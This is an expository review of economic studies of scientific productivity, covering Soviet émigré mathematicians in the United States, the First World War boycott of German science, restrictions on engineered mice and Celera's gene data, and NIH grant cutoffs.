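To estimate the total, Borjas and Doran predicted how much the incumbents would have published from 1992 to 1999 if their careers had followed the patterns of 1970 to 1991. They grouped people by the index of similarity.

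| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of incumbents | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
| All incumbents | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | +371 |
| Incumbents and émigrés | 9,482 | 9,246 | −236 |

The incumbents published about 6% less than predicted, and the émigrés' papers made up for more than half of the shortfall. The remaining gap of 236 papers could be due to chance.

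The least exposed group published 39% more than predicted, which is a reason for caution about the method. The earlier patterns may have been a poor guide to the 1990s, in which case the other predictions may be wrong too. Or these mathematicians may have gained when colleagues in Soviet-style fields lost jobs and journal space. If so, the main regression includes their gain in its estimate of the exposed group's loss.

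A second prediction, for 1992 to 2008, used the main regression with the effect of overlap removed. The incumbents fell short of it by only 149 papers a year, or 2%, which is not statistically significant. Adding the émigrés' 432 papers a year puts the total 284 above the prediction, with a 95% confidence interval from about −40 to +610. The interval includes both zero and 432, the increase expected if the émigrés had displaced nobody. The data suggest strong displacement in the first few years but do not establish how much there was over the longer run.

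Neither total includes entrants, the Americans who began publishing after the émigrés arrived. The émigrés' students published about 0.23 more papers a year than students of American advisers. But only 3% of students had a Soviet adviser, and students of Americans whose interests overlapped with the émigrés' published less than before. Borjas and Doran estimate that the average student lost slightly on balance. This comparison is less reliable because students and advisers choose each other.

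The émigrés may also have improved the quality of American mathematics without adding to its quantity. Total citations were somewhat higher than predicted, but the estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Borjas and Doran add that mathematicians who left the profession might otherwise have proved theorems that led to something more important later.

### Jobs, pages and attention

If research posts or journal space are limited, an influx of mathematicians may raise total output by less than the newcomers publish, or not at all. Suppose a country has 100 research posts, each holder publishes one paper a year, and people without a post stop publishing. Five émigrés who each publish two papers a year take five of the posts. The incumbents lose 5 papers, the émigrés add 10, and the total rises to 105. If the journals print only 100 papers a year, however, the total stays at 100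 and the incumbents lose 10. A count of papers would not show whether better papers had replaced weaker ones.

Academic jobs and funding were scarce in the 1990s. American mathematics departments that awarded doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. At the 82 highest-ranked institutions, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Federal funding for university research in mathematics declined slightly in real terms over the decade. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in the United States, and all of them refused. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs in 1991–92, and 12% of new American PhDs in mathematics were unemployed in 1991.

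Leading researchers also have limited time to read, so a respectable paper that they would once have read may go unread when better ones arrive.

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, set out the opposing forces in a simple model. Output depends on the stock of ideas I, on resources K such as posts and computers, and on the number of mathematicians L:

output = I^φ × K^α × L^(1−α).

Here φ measures how much everyone benefits from a larger stock of ideas, and α measures how much output depends on resources. If ideas grow in proportion to the number of mathematicians, and that number rises by a small percentage m, each mathematician's productivity changes by

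- (φ − α) × m if resources are fixed;
- φ × m if resources grow in step with the number of mathematicians.

The émigrés increased the supply of mathematicians in the United States by 1.1%, or by 3.4% after adjusting for their greater output. With hypothetical values of 0.1 for φ and 0.3 for α, a 3.4% increase lowers each person's productivity by 0.7% if resources are fixed and raises it by 0.3% if resources expand. The arrivals can therefore harm or help incumbents, depending on whether more posts are funded.

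Total output in this model still grows by 2.7% when resources are fixed, since (1 − 0.3 + 0.1) × 3.4 is about 2.7. Ordinary crowding makes each person less productive without cancelling the newcomers' contribution. Total output stays flat only if the limits are tighter than in this example, such as when journals have a fixed number of pages.

The 11,000 or so mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union also added to the competition, because they could now send their papers to Western journals. Borjas and Doran repeated their regression in 26 countries. Among the ten with the most mathematicians, losses tended to be larger where émigrés had added more to the country's supply of mathematicians. But ten countries is a small sample, and emigration does not explain the results well in several other countries. Hungary received 5 émigrés, the Netherlands 7 and India 8, yet the estimated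 effect of overlap was close to the American one in India and larger in the other two. This may be because mathematicians competed for space in international journals, or because the similarity index tends to single out prolific people.

### Leaving Soviet-style fields

Americans could also respond by changing subject. *Cognitive Mobility*, by Borjas and Doran, compares people who started in one of the ten largest Soviet fields with those who started elsewhere, among those who published their first paper before 1992. In the 1980s, people who had started in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35% of their later papers on other subjects. By 2005, the share was about 50%. People who had started in other fields showed no matching move towards Soviet-style ones. After adjusting for career stage and calendar year, the relative change was about 12 percentage points.

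Mathematicians tended to move out of these fields, whereas one would expect them to have moved in if Soviet ideas had mainly made the fields more productive. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on how many papers journals would print. The most prolific mathematicians were much less likely to leave, and Borjas and Doran infer that they gained the most from the new ideas.

New American mathematicians also avoided Soviet-style fields. The share who began in one fell from about 33% in 1989 to about 22% in 2007. This share fell by 5.5 percentage points more in the United States than in the rest of the world, excluding the former Soviet Union.

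The émigrés in America probably caused only part of the movement out of these fields. The movement was about 9 percentage points among mathematicians in other countries and only 3 points more among Americans. Émigrés had also gone to those other countries, where they raised the supply of mathematicians by 2.0% after adjusting for output, so they may have caused some of the 9-point movement by displacing mathematicians there. Competition from mathematicians still in Russia or a worldwide loss of interest in these subjects may also have contributed.

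For Americans who had started in a Soviet-style field, the average gap before their first paper on another subject grew from 2.3 years to 5.1. Borjas and Doran acknowledge that they cannot tell whether learning a new subject slowed people down or whether people already struggling to publish decided to change subject.

### What happened to the mathematicians who stayed

If rivals displace one another, the departure of some should help those who stay. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran tested this on the 11,173 mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. For each one, they calculated the share of each of three groups that had emigrated, weighted by publications: people working in the same fields, people at the same institution, and coauthors.

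Emigrants were more productive than those who stayed, and a department in decline might have lost more people. Because emigration was not random, the estimates rely on an instrument, the share of each group with a surname listed in an encyclopedia of notable Russian Jews. Discrimination at home and automatic citizenship in Israel gave Jewish mathematicians more reason to leave, and 17.4% of those with such surnames emigrated, compared with 7.8% of the others. Someone choosing a field or a coauthor in 1980 could hardly have taken this pattern of emigration into account.

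Mathematicians who stayed published about 7% more when an extra 10% of the mathematicians in their fields left. The estimate for all papers is only marginally significant once losses of coauthors and of colleagues at the same institution are included, but the rise in papers in leading journals was clearer. Losing colleagues at the same institution had no consistent effect, much as Waldinger found for German professors. Losing coauthors made no difference on average, but among the 5% of mathematicians with the best coauthors, output fell by about 8% for every 10% of their coauthors who left. Like the coauthors of stars who died, these mathematicians also wrote fewer papers that did not involve the coauthors they had lost.

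These results help explain why studies of lost scientists seem to disagree. A mathematician can be a valuable partner to a few people and a rival to many others, so the estimated effect of losing one depends on whose output a study measures. The results also show that the effect on American output differs from the effect on world output, because mathematicians in Russia gained some of what American incumbents lost to displacement, and the émigrés would have written some of their papers had they stayed at home.

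According to a VoxEU column, scientists who compete for scarce resources could produce more in total by collaborating. The evidence for this is limited. In Russia, the departure of coauthors clearly hurt only mathematicians whose coauthors were outstanding. In the United States, writing with an émigré was associated with avoiding a loss, not with a gain.

### Larger teams

Soviet ideas could also change how mathematicians worked. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis tested the theory that researchers specialise more and work in larger teams as the amount they need to know grows. They looked at theoretical mathematics papers from 1970 to 2010, excluding those with Soviet authors. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in subfields where the Soviets had been strong, and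 from 1.26 to 1.55 in the others. They estimated by regression that the extra growth was about 8%, and it began only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Agrawal and colleagues found the same pattern of team growth in Japanese journals, although Japan took in very few émigrés, which suggests that teams did not grow because people were competing harder for jobs. Authors in the Soviet-rich subfields also cited more Soviet work and published in fewer fields. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), keeps the same main conclusion.

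This supports the view that Soviet ideas spread and mattered even where total output did not visibly grow. It also affects how to read the paper counts, because Borjas and Doran gave every author full credit for a joint paper. If two incumbents write one paper together instead of one each, each is still credited with one paper, and the data don't show the drop from two papers to one. Larger teams in Soviet-style fields could therefore hide some of the loss in distinct papers.

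### Why the chemists' fields grew

Neither the German nor the Soviet study found that people already in the field became more productive, so their results are less contradictory than they first appear.

| | German chemists | Soviet mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Émigrés to the United States | 26 | 336 |
| Outcome | Patents in each field | Papers by each person |
| American incumbents | No meaningful gain | Fewer papers where work overlapped |
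| American entrants | 35% more in émigré fields | Smaller share starting in Soviet-style fields |
| Total | 31% more patents | No clear change, leaving out entrants |

The clearest difference between chemistry and mathematics involves researchers new to the field. These entrants produced the growth that Moser and colleagues found in chemistry, but the totals for mathematics exclude them. Counting them would probably not have revealed similar growth in Soviet-style mathematics, because young Americans were turning to other subjects, though it might change the estimate for American mathematics as a whole.

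Differences in resources plausibly explain why entrants behaved so differently. The number of patents is not fixed, and a young chemist in the 1940s could join a growing industry, while a young mathematician in 1992 competed for a nearly fixed number of university posts with people who had already published 15 or 20 papers. The number of émigrés may also have mattered. Twenty-six chemists could hardly have crowded out many American inventors, even if their ideas spread widely, whereas the Soviet émigrés came to write an eighth of the American papers in some fields.

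Timing is another possible explanation. The gains in chemistry peaked two or three decades after the dismissals, while the data on mathematicians end in 2008, only 16 years after the influx. A later gain is possible, but the share of entrants choosing Soviet-style fields was still low in 2007.

The two designs also differ in reliability. The chemistry estimate is based on only 13 patent holders. The mathematics estimate is based on thousands of people, but it depends on how one measures overlap. The true difference between the two cases may be smaller than the published difference.

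The case of the mathematicians shows that a strong group can add little to total output, at least for several years, when posts and journal pages are limited. The incumbents' losses alone would not reveal this, because the same losses can occur whether total output stays flat, rises or falls. Suppose the incumbents in a field publish 20 fewer papers a year after a strong group arrives, and the group itself publishes 20. Total output is flat if nothing else changes, rises by 30 if the group also attracts newcomers who publish 30 papers a year, and falls by 10 if it instead deters young people who would have published 10.

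## Disrupted access to foreign research, materials and data

Soviet mathematicians brought Americans new ideas and new competition at the same time, so studies of American output could measure only the net effect. Other events change what researchers can use without moving anyone, as when a war delays foreign journals or a company attaches conditions to the use of a laboratory mouse or a gene sequence. If economists can tell who depended on these resources beforehand, they can estimate how much the change in access affected research.

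### The First World War and the boycott of German science

Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The First World War split most of the scientific world into an Allied camp, including Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, among them 14 Nobel laureates in science, publicly defended Germany's military actions in Belgium. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of German scientists, and every international conference excluded Germans in 1919. About half still did in 1925. The International Congress of Mathematicians had 70 delegates from Germany in 1912, none in 1920 or 1924, and 106 in 1928, two years after the boycott ended.

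Journals also arrived late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the delays using the dates Harvard's librarians stamped on each issue. A German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. In the years they checked, the average delay never exceeded 57 days for the main French journal or 27 days for the British journal *Nature*. The German physics journal *Annalen der Physik* reached the University of Heidelberg much sooner than Harvard, so problems at the German publishers can't explain most of the delay.

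Scientists then cited less research from the other camp. Iaria and colleagues examined 35,126 papers and sorted their references to work from the previous five years by whether the cited authors worked in the same country, an allied country or the other camp. They report that the other camp's share of references fell by 85%. This figure exaggerates the fall in that share because it is measured relative to the change in the home country's share, which was rising. Their yearly estimates imply that the other camp's share fell from about 26% before the war to about 7% around its end, then partly recovered during the 1920s.

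Scientists seem to have cited less of the enemy's newer research mostly because they did not know about it. If they had been reading it but refusing to cite it, they should also have stopped citing what the enemy had published before the war, but citations to that older work did not fall disproportionately.

The two camps' research topics also diverged. The researchers compared the titles of papers using a method that recognises words with related meanings. After 1914, titles from opposite camps became less alike by about half a standard deviation, relative to titles from the same country. Titles from allied countries showed no clear change. Two groups that lose contact may explore more ideas between them, so this divergence need not have been bad for science. Whether it was depends on what happened to their output.

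### American biochemists and American biologists

The war affected whole countries, so comparing countries would mix the loss of foreign research with the war's other effects. Iaria and colleagues instead compared fields within countries, based on what each field had cited before the war. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and 32% of American biochemists' references to frontier research were to work from the Central camp. For American biologists, who relied more on American and British work, the figure was 6%. When German journals stopped arriving, American biochemists therefore lost access to more of the frontier research they relied on than American biologists did.

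"Frontier" here means the 1% of papers in each field that later scientists have cited most, counting citations up to the present. The sample is the 8,734 scientists who held a university post by 1914 and published in one of 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. The main regression is

papers per year = γ(scientist) + δ(year) + β₁ × (after 1914) × (reliance on the other camp) + β₂ × (after 1914) × (reliance on allies) + other terms.

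Reliance is the share of a field's prewar references that went to frontier research from the other camp, or from allied countries. The other terms control for career stage and reliance on less important research. The coefficient β₁ measures the extra change in output after 1914 for scientists who had relied on the other camp's frontier research, compared with those who had relied on their own country's.

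The estimate implies that American biochemists published about 0.15 fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed like the biologists', a loss of 33%. The standard error is large, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 57%. Italian physicists, who depended even more on the other camp, lost about 55% of their output compared with a field that cited frontier work only from home.

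Scientists who had published more than the median for their field before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as those who had published less, partly because they had more output to lose. Relative to their prewar output, the less productive half lost more.

Iaria and colleagues also argue that the very best papers matter most, because β₁ is −1.73 when the frontier is the top 1% of papers, −0.78 when it is the top 3% and −0.38 when it is the top 5%. Each coefficient gives the loss per unit of reliance, so the total loss also depends on the share of references that went to frontier papers from the other camp. Over the whole period, that share was about 1.3% for the top 1% and 2.9% for the top 3%. Multiplying each coefficient by its share gives almost the same total loss, as would be expected if papers ranked between 1% and 3% added little. That supports the argument,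 but the confidence intervals overlap enough that the difference between the coefficients could be due to chance.

### New words, patents and Nobel nominations

A count of papers doesn't show whether the missing ones were important, and the war had distorted citations. The researchers therefore looked for new words in the titles of papers, such as "isotope" and "superconductor", on the theory that scientists need new words for new concepts. They then searched the text of 2.5 million American patents for these words and counted how often each appeared 15 to 30 years after its first use in a title. The physicist Albert Hull put "magnetron" in a title in 1923, and the word later appeared in 997 patents, including some for radar and microwave ovens.

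Relative to biologists, American biochemists introduced 0.07 standard deviations fewer new words after 1914, and 0.05 standard deviations fewer new words that later appeared in patents. The second result suggests that the loss affected technology as well as basic science. But an inventor could use the same word as a paper, perhaps decades later, without the invention depending on that paper.

Iaria and colleagues used Nobel Prize nominations to measure the most important research. The archive doesn't identify the work that led to each nomination, so they assigned nominees their most cited paper published before their last nomination. A scientist's yearly chance of publishing such a paper fell by 0.001 in a field like American biochemistry, relative to one like American biology. Before the war, the chance had also been 0.001 in fields that relied on foreign research, so they conclude that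 the war and boycott "effectively wiped out" these scientists' chances.

That conclusion is too precise for the data. Both figures are rounded to one digit, so the true loss could be anything from about a third of the original chance to more than all of it. The sample also has only 234 nominees. There is reasonably good evidence that exposed scientists produced less Nobel-level research, but only weak evidence that they produced almost none.

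### Lost journals or a lost war?

The main doubt about the study is whether exposed fields suffered for some other reason connected with the war. Chemists, for example, worked on poison gas, and many had relied on German research. Excluding chemists hardly changes the estimates, and neither does controlling for combat on a country's territory and its war deaths. The estimates also hold when scientists are compared only with others in the same camp, field and year, which removes anything that affected all Allied chemists equally. The researchers also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found no sign that scientists who relied on foreign work were more likely to die.

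Scientists who had relied on allied countries provide another test. Their journals were delayed much less, so they should have lost less. Their estimated loss is about half as large and could be zero. But the difference between the two kinds of reliance could also be due to chance in the main regression (p = 0.14). With the stricter controls, the difference is clear when the frontier is the top 3% or 5% of papers, but not when it is the top 1%.

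The timing is harder to interpret. Before 1914, the output of scientists who relied on the other camp had been rising relative to that of others. Iaria and colleagues point out that if the rise would have continued, they have underestimated the loss. If these fields were having a boom that would have ended anyway, however, they have overestimated it. By 1927, German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but output in these fields had still not recovered by 1930. Lost contacts and weaker training for young scientists could explain this, but so could a cause unrelated to access.

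Some of the difference may also be displacement, if biologists filled space in general journals that American biochemists no longer used.

### Tensions between the United States and China

Political conflict has more recently disrupted research between the United States and China, although scientists in both countries can still read each other's papers. In 2018, the NIH began investigating whether researchers had concealed foreign ties, often with China. In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used data on more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those who had collaborated with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the output of scientists with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the other group, especially when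 papers were weighted by impact. The fall was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and collaborated more with China. Some of it may reflect the COVID-19 pandemic, which overlapped with the last two years of data and may have disrupted work with China differently from work with other countries.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Scientists in China cited American research much less, but their average productivity did not fall. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6%.

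The result for scientists in China looks like the opposite of what happened after 1914, when fields that lost touch with foreign research also published less. A likely reason is that citations measured different things in the two periods. A chemist in 1917 could not cite a German article that had not arrived, but a chemist in Beijing in 2019 could read an American article online and choose to cite something else. The losses in the United States also reflect more than lost access to research, because an investigation can take up a scientist's time, end collaborations and make other scientists afraid to start new ones.

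### Cheaper access to engineered mice

Restrictions on a single research tool allow a narrower comparison than a war does. Biologists often study a disease in mice whose genes they have altered. The chemical company DuPont held intellectual property rights over some kinds of engineered mice, and academics had to accept its conditions to use them. In the late 1990s, the NIH signed agreements that limited these conditions for academics. The agreements did not cover other engineered mice.

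Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment in *Of Mice and Academics*. They linked each mouse to a scientific paper about it and followed later research that built on that paper. Their difference-in-differences estimate compares mice covered by the agreements with mice that were not. A 2008 draft reported that citations to papers on the covered mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to papers on the others, according to a summary by the economist Heidi Williams.

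Murray and colleagues attribute the increase in research to a much greater variety of research paths. Openness also encouraged researchers who had not worked with the mice before to start using them. Newcomers also accounted for much of the growth in the fields of German émigré chemists and of star scientists who died.

Economists had reasons to expect either result. Aghion (2016) contrasted two views of openness in a lecture on the study (*Économie de la science*). On the "appropriability" view, a line of research pays off only when somebody completes its applied stage, so scientists have less reason to do the early work if they can't claim part of the eventual profit. Openness would then reduce the number of new mice. On the "control rights" view, scientists' freedom to choose their own directions matters more. Openness would then make research more varied, because nobody has to ask an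 owner's permission to try something new.

The mouse study supports the second view for academic research, since the published version finds no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after the agreements. This result is less reassuring about companies, because academics can often pay for a new mouse with a grant and may never have expected to profit from it.

The main doubt is whether the covered mice would have become more popular anyway. DuPont's rights applied to particular kinds of mice rather than a random selection, and some of these may have been based on techniques biologists were just beginning to adopt. Researchers may also have switched from other mice to the covered ones, in which case the estimate would count each switch twice.

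### Genes that Celera sequenced first

In the sequencing of the human genome, the restrictions lasted two years at most, and everybody knew roughly when they would end. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and, under a rule its leaders agreed on in 1996, released each sequence within a day of producing it. A private company, Celera, began sequencing in 1999 and published a draft of the genome in 2001. The public project continued until 2003 and by then had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

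Until the public project sequenced a gene, Celera controlled its own data on that gene through contracts. Academics could use the data for free for non-commercial research but could not redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to develop a product needed a licence. Pharmaceutical companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the data would soon be free.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examined whether these short-lived restrictions reduced later research. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 genes known at the time of the study. The table compares Celera's genes with those that the public project sequenced in 2001.

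| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Suspected or established link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. Scientists had published less about them before 2001. When Williams adjusted for those earlier publications, the gap in later publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests shrank from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

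Her second comparison follows each gene over time, which removes any lasting difference in how promising the genes were. While Celera held a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year about it, a drop equal to 45% of the average for all genes. The probability of a suspected or established link to a trait was 8.3 percentage points lower, a drop equal to 22% of the average.

The third comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes came first, so the order seems close to random. Research on each group picked up when its genes became public, and the two groups soon had similar numbers of publications per year. But scientists' knowledge of the genes released in 2003 stayed about a year behind their knowledge of those released in 2002. This is consistent with the extra year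 of restriction causing a one-year delay in research that scientists never made up.

Williams summarises the losses as 20 to 30%, but the individual estimates vary more widely. For publications, they range from 15% in the adjusted comparison to 45% in the second comparison. If restrictions cause a delay that scientists never make up, no single percentage can describe the loss, because a one-year delay removes a larger share of the total research on a gene after three years of study than after thirty.

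The restrictions had an effect even though Celera and a company with a promising idea could both profit from a licence. Williams suggests several reasons why such deals failed. Celera could not know how much a test would cost to develop, so the two sides could disagree about a fair price. A company also had to reveal its idea to negotiate, and Celera, which developed its own products, might have copied it. One academic scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistributing the data stopped her from sharing it with her own graduate students.

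The main doubt is whether scientists who avoided Celera's genes studied other genes instead. Williams acknowledges that they may have, and notes that the loss would then come from scientists working on less suitable genes rather than doing less research.

### Why gene patents may have mattered less

Companies and universities also applied for patents on human genes, and many people feared that the patents would block research in the same way. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) linked the genes named in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and commercial investment, and found that, on average, patents had no quantitatively important effect on either.

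Genes that were later patented already looked more valuable than other genes, whereas Celera's genes had looked less valuable. A simple comparison would therefore make Celera's restrictions look too harmful and patents look too harmless, or even helpful. Sampat and Williams used two designs to avoid this bias. The first compares genes in applications that the patent office granted with genes in those it refused. The second uses the patent examiner's leniency as an instrument, because an applicant who happens to get a lenient examiner is more likely to receive a patent for reasons unrelated to the gene.

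The two gene studies can both be right because a patent restricts the use of a gene, while Celera's contracts restricted access to the sequence. A patent publishes the sequence, so any scientist can read it, and academics can often work on a patented gene without the owner noticing or objecting. Scientists had to agree to Celera's terms before seeing its data, and they could not share the data with colleagues who had not agreed.

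The studies also have different counterfactuals. Williams compares genes under Celera's contracts with what would have happened if those genes had always been public. Sampat and Williams compare patented genes with genes whose patent applications failed. If an application is enough to deter researchers, both groups lose research and the comparison will not show it. An average effect near zero could also hide a few patents that did real harm. I would put more weight on the difference between patents and contracts, since it explains why contracts would deter researchers and patents would not, but neither study tests this directly.

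### Valuing a tool and valuing its maker

Access studies estimate the value of having something researchers share, such as a journal, a mouse or a sequence, compared with not having it. The contribution of whoever made it depends on a different counterfactual, in which researchers get it whenever somebody else would have made it.

A simple case shows how far apart these can be. A laboratory creates a mouse that allows biologists to write 12 papers a year that they could not otherwise write, and they use it for 20 years. The mouse is worth 240 papers. If another laboratory would have created the same mouse 18 months later, the first laboratory's contribution through the mouse is only 18 papers:

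12 papers a year × 1.5 years = 18 papers.

A study of restricted access could help to estimate the 12, but it would provide no information about the 18 months.

Celera shows the difference more clearly, because its restrictions may have harmed research while its existence helped. The public project had planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the project moved its target to 2003 and decided to release an early draft, and many observers credited the competition. Without Celera, scientists would still have had to wait beyond 2001 for the public project to sequence the 1,682 genes and make them freely available, perhaps for longer than they did.

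A rough calculation suggests that even a small speed-up in the release of other genes would have outweighed Celera's restrictions. Celera held 1,047 genes for about a year and 635 for about two, or roughly 2,300 gene-years. If its entry brought forward the release of the other 26,200 genes by an average of just over a month, the gain would also be about 2,300 gene-years. Some of those genes had already been released when Celera entered, so the break-even point may be two or three months instead of one. But the calculation overstates the harm from the restrictions, because it treats a restricted gene as though nobody could study it. Williams does not estimate the effect of Celera's entry, and presents her results only as harm from the restrictions, given that Celera had entered.

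The value of access is also difficult to divide among the people who produced the research or materials. If two journals both report a new method, a reader who loses access to one can still learn the method from the other. Adding up the separate losses would therefore value the journals at zero, even though losing both would deprive the reader of the method. By contrast, if a project needs both a mouse and a gene sequence, losing either one stops the project, so adding up the losses would count the project's value twice. The boycott interrupted access to German science as a whole, and the resulting estimate can't be split among the chemists who produced that science.

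### Less research or less publishing?

Most of these estimates rely on publications, which can fall even if scientists do the same amount of research. After 1914, a British chemist who used to publish in a German journal may have had nowhere to send a finished paper. Iaria and colleagues checked this by counting only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp. With the strict controls, the coefficient is −1.48, compared with −1.67 for all journals, so lost access to enemy journals explains little of the decline. The check would miss papers redirected to minor journals outside the 160 in the data, as well as secret military research. The evidence from new words and Nobel nominations has the same limitation, because both measures start from published papers.

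Williams has better evidence on whether research fell or only publication did. Companies often have less reason to publish than academics do, so restrictions that shifted research from universities to companies would lower the number of papers even if the amount of research stayed the same. But a diagnostic test has to be offered to patients to be of commercial use, whoever developed it, and there were fewer tests for Celera's genes too. If researchers had held back finished papers until the restrictions ended, publications should also have jumped when each gene became public and then fallen. Instead, publications rose and stayed at the higher level.

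Counts of papers or tests cannot fully capture research that nobody attempted. Iaria and colleagues studied scientists who already had university posts by 1914, which keeps changes in who entered the profession from distorting the results. But their sample leaves out a student who would have become a biochemist in 1920 and chose biology because German biochemistry was out of reach. Williams counts research on one gene at a time, and so could miss a project that needed hundreds of genes at once and became impractical because Celera held some of them. If that project would have covered Celera's genes and public ones equally, its loss would lower the paper counts for both by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged.

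Events that restore access can reveal some of this missing work. Before the NIH agreements, a biologist who had never used DuPont's mice would not have appeared in any data on mouse research, whether the conditions had deterred them or they weren't interested. The agreements removed many of the conditions, and the newcomers who then began using the mice are evidence that the conditions had kept some people out.

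## Grant cutoffs and funding windfalls

Researchers who win grants usually publish more than researchers whose applications fail. This would be true even if the money made no difference, because funders try to pick the people most likely to succeed. Suppose half of a funder's applicants will each write 15 papers over the next five years and the other half will each write 10, whether or not they get a grant. If the funder can tell the two halves apart and funds everyone in the first and no one in the second, the winners will each publish five more papers than the losers, even though the grants had no effect.

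Economists need a natural experiment to measure the effect of grant funding. Much of the evidence comes from the NIH, which ranks applications by score and keeps records of those it rejects.

### Applicants on either side of the line

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the NIH chose among grant applications in the years it covers. A panel of scientists gave each application a raw score from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst), and the NIH converted the score into a rank among the applications that panel had reviewed. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funded the applications in its area in order of rank until its budget ran out. The worst rank that still won funding is called the payline.

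This procedure allows a regression discontinuity at the payline, and some evidence suggests that applicants just above and below it are alike. Among 8,704 funded grants within 25 places of the line, a grant one place higher in the queue produced only 0.007 more publications, a difference that could be due to chance. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) similarly found no systematic evidence that reviewers at New Zealand's Marsden Fund could predict which second-round proposals would succeed.

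However, the NIH does not follow the order strictly. An institute sometimes skips an application or funds one from below the line, and a rejected applicant can revise and resubmit the proposal. Comparing funded with unfunded applicants near the line would therefore bring back the original problem, because officials may have made exceptions for the most promising people. Researchers can avoid this by using which side of the line an applicant fell on as an instrument for receiving the grant.

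Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of applicants just above the line end up with a grant, compared with 20% of those just below it. Over five years, the first group publishes an average of 14.6 papers each and the second group 14. The effect of a grant is the gap in papers divided by the gap in funding:

(14.6 − 14) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 1 paper.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this approach in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They studied applications from 1980 to 2000 for the NIH's standard research grant, the R01, and compared each applicant's score with the relevant cutoff. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Similarly, Gush and colleagues found that Marsden Fund grants were associated with 3 to 5% more publications a year.

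### One grant or funding as a whole

One extra paper seems a poor return on $1.7 million. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that rejected applicants found other funding, so the study did not compare funded researchers with unfunded ones. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they could not observe all the money that applicants received from elsewhere.

If losing applicants find money elsewhere, the effect of winning one grant is much smaller than the effect of funding overall. Suppose a typical losing applicant raises $1.3 million from a foundation. The winner of a $1.7 million grant then has only $0.4 million more to spend, and that difference produces the one extra paper. At the same rate, the full $1.7 million would pay for just over four papers.

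If the foundation would otherwise have given its money to another biologist, that biologist now has less to spend and may do less research. This loss would result from the NIH's decision, but a study that compares winning and losing applicants would not count it.

The relevant figure depends on who is using it. A funder estimating how much its grant will change one scientist's publications should expect a small effect if other funders are ready to support that scientist. A legislature deciding whether to cut research spending across the country needs the effect of funding as a whole, because scientists who lose grants may have no other source of money.

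A cutoff study also cannot show how a grant affects applicants far from the cutoff, where there is hardly anyone to compare because almost all of the best applicants get funded and almost none of the worst do. The best applicants might easily find other money, so that the grant would change little, or they might have ideas that make unusually good use of it. A weak applicant might have no other source of money, but also little to publish.

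### Chance differences between research areas

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* measures the effect of NIH money on areas of research rather than individual applicants. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat defined an area as a disease combined with a scientific approach, such as cancer and cell signalling, and tracked each area's funding year by year. Their data cover 153,076 grants awarded between 1980 and 2005, and patents granted up to 2012.

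An area may get more money because it has become more promising, in which case companies would probably have patented more there anyway. To avoid this problem, the study uses a quirk in how the NIH ranks applications. An application's place in its institute's queue depends on its rank within its review panel, which also reviews applications about other diseases. A good cancer application can therefore miss the payline because the same panel happened to receive several strong applications about heart disease.

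The study illustrates the calculation with two areas of cancer research, cell signalling and tumour physiology. Each has five applications close to the payline, all asking for $2 million. If chance alone decided, each area would expect to receive half of the $10 million it had asked for. In fact, cell signalling wins two grants and tumour physiology three:

windfall = actual funding − expected funding

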